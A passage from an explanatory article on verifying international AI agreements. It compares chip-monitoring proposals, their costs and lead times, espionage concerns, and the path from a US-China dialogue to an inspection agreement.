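An excess of 3.5 times the usual variation would rarely happen by chance, so a verifier that waited long enough would catch this host. But if the verifier knew the honest rate only to within 10%, the extra 120 alarms could mean that the rate was a little higher than it thought. Long trials before the agreement takes effect would help it measure the rate more precisely, as long as the host's ordinary work didn't change much afterwards.

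This objection applies less to custody claims than to rules on use. Checking a file against its hash requires no judgment, and neither does reading a chip's serial number. Repeating the hash calculation will usually distinguish a faulty reading from a real mismatch. If a seal opens or a camera fails, the verifier can compare the event with other records. An alarm from one seal, with normal camera images and no repair ticket, looks like a fault. If the nearest camera failed in the same minute, tampering is much more likely.

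Some cases would remain ambiguous, because a real power failure and a staged one can leave identical records. When there is only one unexplained gap, there are no other events to average it with.

### The dispute over what is feasible

Cankaya's approach relies mainly on physical monitoring. Cameras, sensors and vetted guards of diverse backgrounds would make sure that nobody rewired or replaced the devices, so nobody would need to prove that a complex chip was clean. His design targets, which are not cost estimates, are installation within weeks or months at under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, that is under $300 million, and ideally under $30 million.

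Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors would instead put an openly designed guarantee processor beside each AI chip and let both sides inspect it. The gateway can only record what a cluster has sent. Aarne and Petrie want the processor to also support verifiable claims about what a chip will do, such as refusing work that breaks an agreement. That would be much more useful to a verifier, but it depends on the kind of inspection that Cankaya distrusts, and it would take years.

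*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, so that a failure in one isn't fatal: security features in AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. According to the paper, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

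Harack and colleagues compare AI agreements with earlier ones. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published their report, several possible AI agreements closely resemble past agreements on sensitive information and dual-use resources, and are about as difficult to verify. The comparison is more encouraging for chips than for weights, because past inspectors mostly dealt with objects that could not be copied quickly, as weights can.

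| Equipment | Cost or lead time |
|---|---|
| Demonstration gateway | A small team of engineers for a few months |
| Monitoring equipment for existing clusters | Weeks or months to install, as a target |
| Tamper-evident enclosures for AI servers | One to three years |
| New AI chips with built-in checks | One to four years to design, then about three to four more to displace older chips |

Software restrictions may push serious work onto unmonitored hardware, and critics see other problems even with the quicker options. One reader of the draft pointed out that the host might exploit its control over how its traffic was grouped and labelled. Another said the scheme fails if a government can build data centers that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, and said the solution to hidden data centers was more political than technical.

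Both proponents and critics of these proposals worry about espionage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. A neutral inspectorate might seem less threatening than a rival's, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, the paper suggests that a national verification office hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

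Research funding has been small compared with the task. The same paper reports $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the guarantee processor and related devices, with another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for a broader group of hardware methods. Even the higher total is less than 0.5% of the price of 100,000 AI chips. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, calls for a dedicated, publicly backed program of open research. It argues that the technology would also have commercial uses, since data center operators could prove to customers that nobody had altered their workloads.

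### From a dialogue to an inspection agreement

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. The two governments would need a further agreement that named the sites, admitted inspectors and specified the equipment before either had the right to count the other's chips, seal its servers or record the hashes of its models.

They would also have to choose the third party whose computer sits in the closed room, set the limit on faults, and decide who investigates when the devices disagree. In a reciprocal agreement, each country would be the host at its own data centers and the verifier at the other's, so it would have to accept in its own buildings any instrument it wanted to install in its rival's.

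Technical work can begin before governments agree on any of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends running pilot projects with companies and government AI institutes, then having leading security specialists attack the equipment, and only then manufacturing it on a large scale. American and Russian laboratories worked together on information barriers for years without a treaty requiring them. A dialogue could similarly let specialists from both rivals build a small gateway and try to defeat it, using a test cluster that held no secrets.
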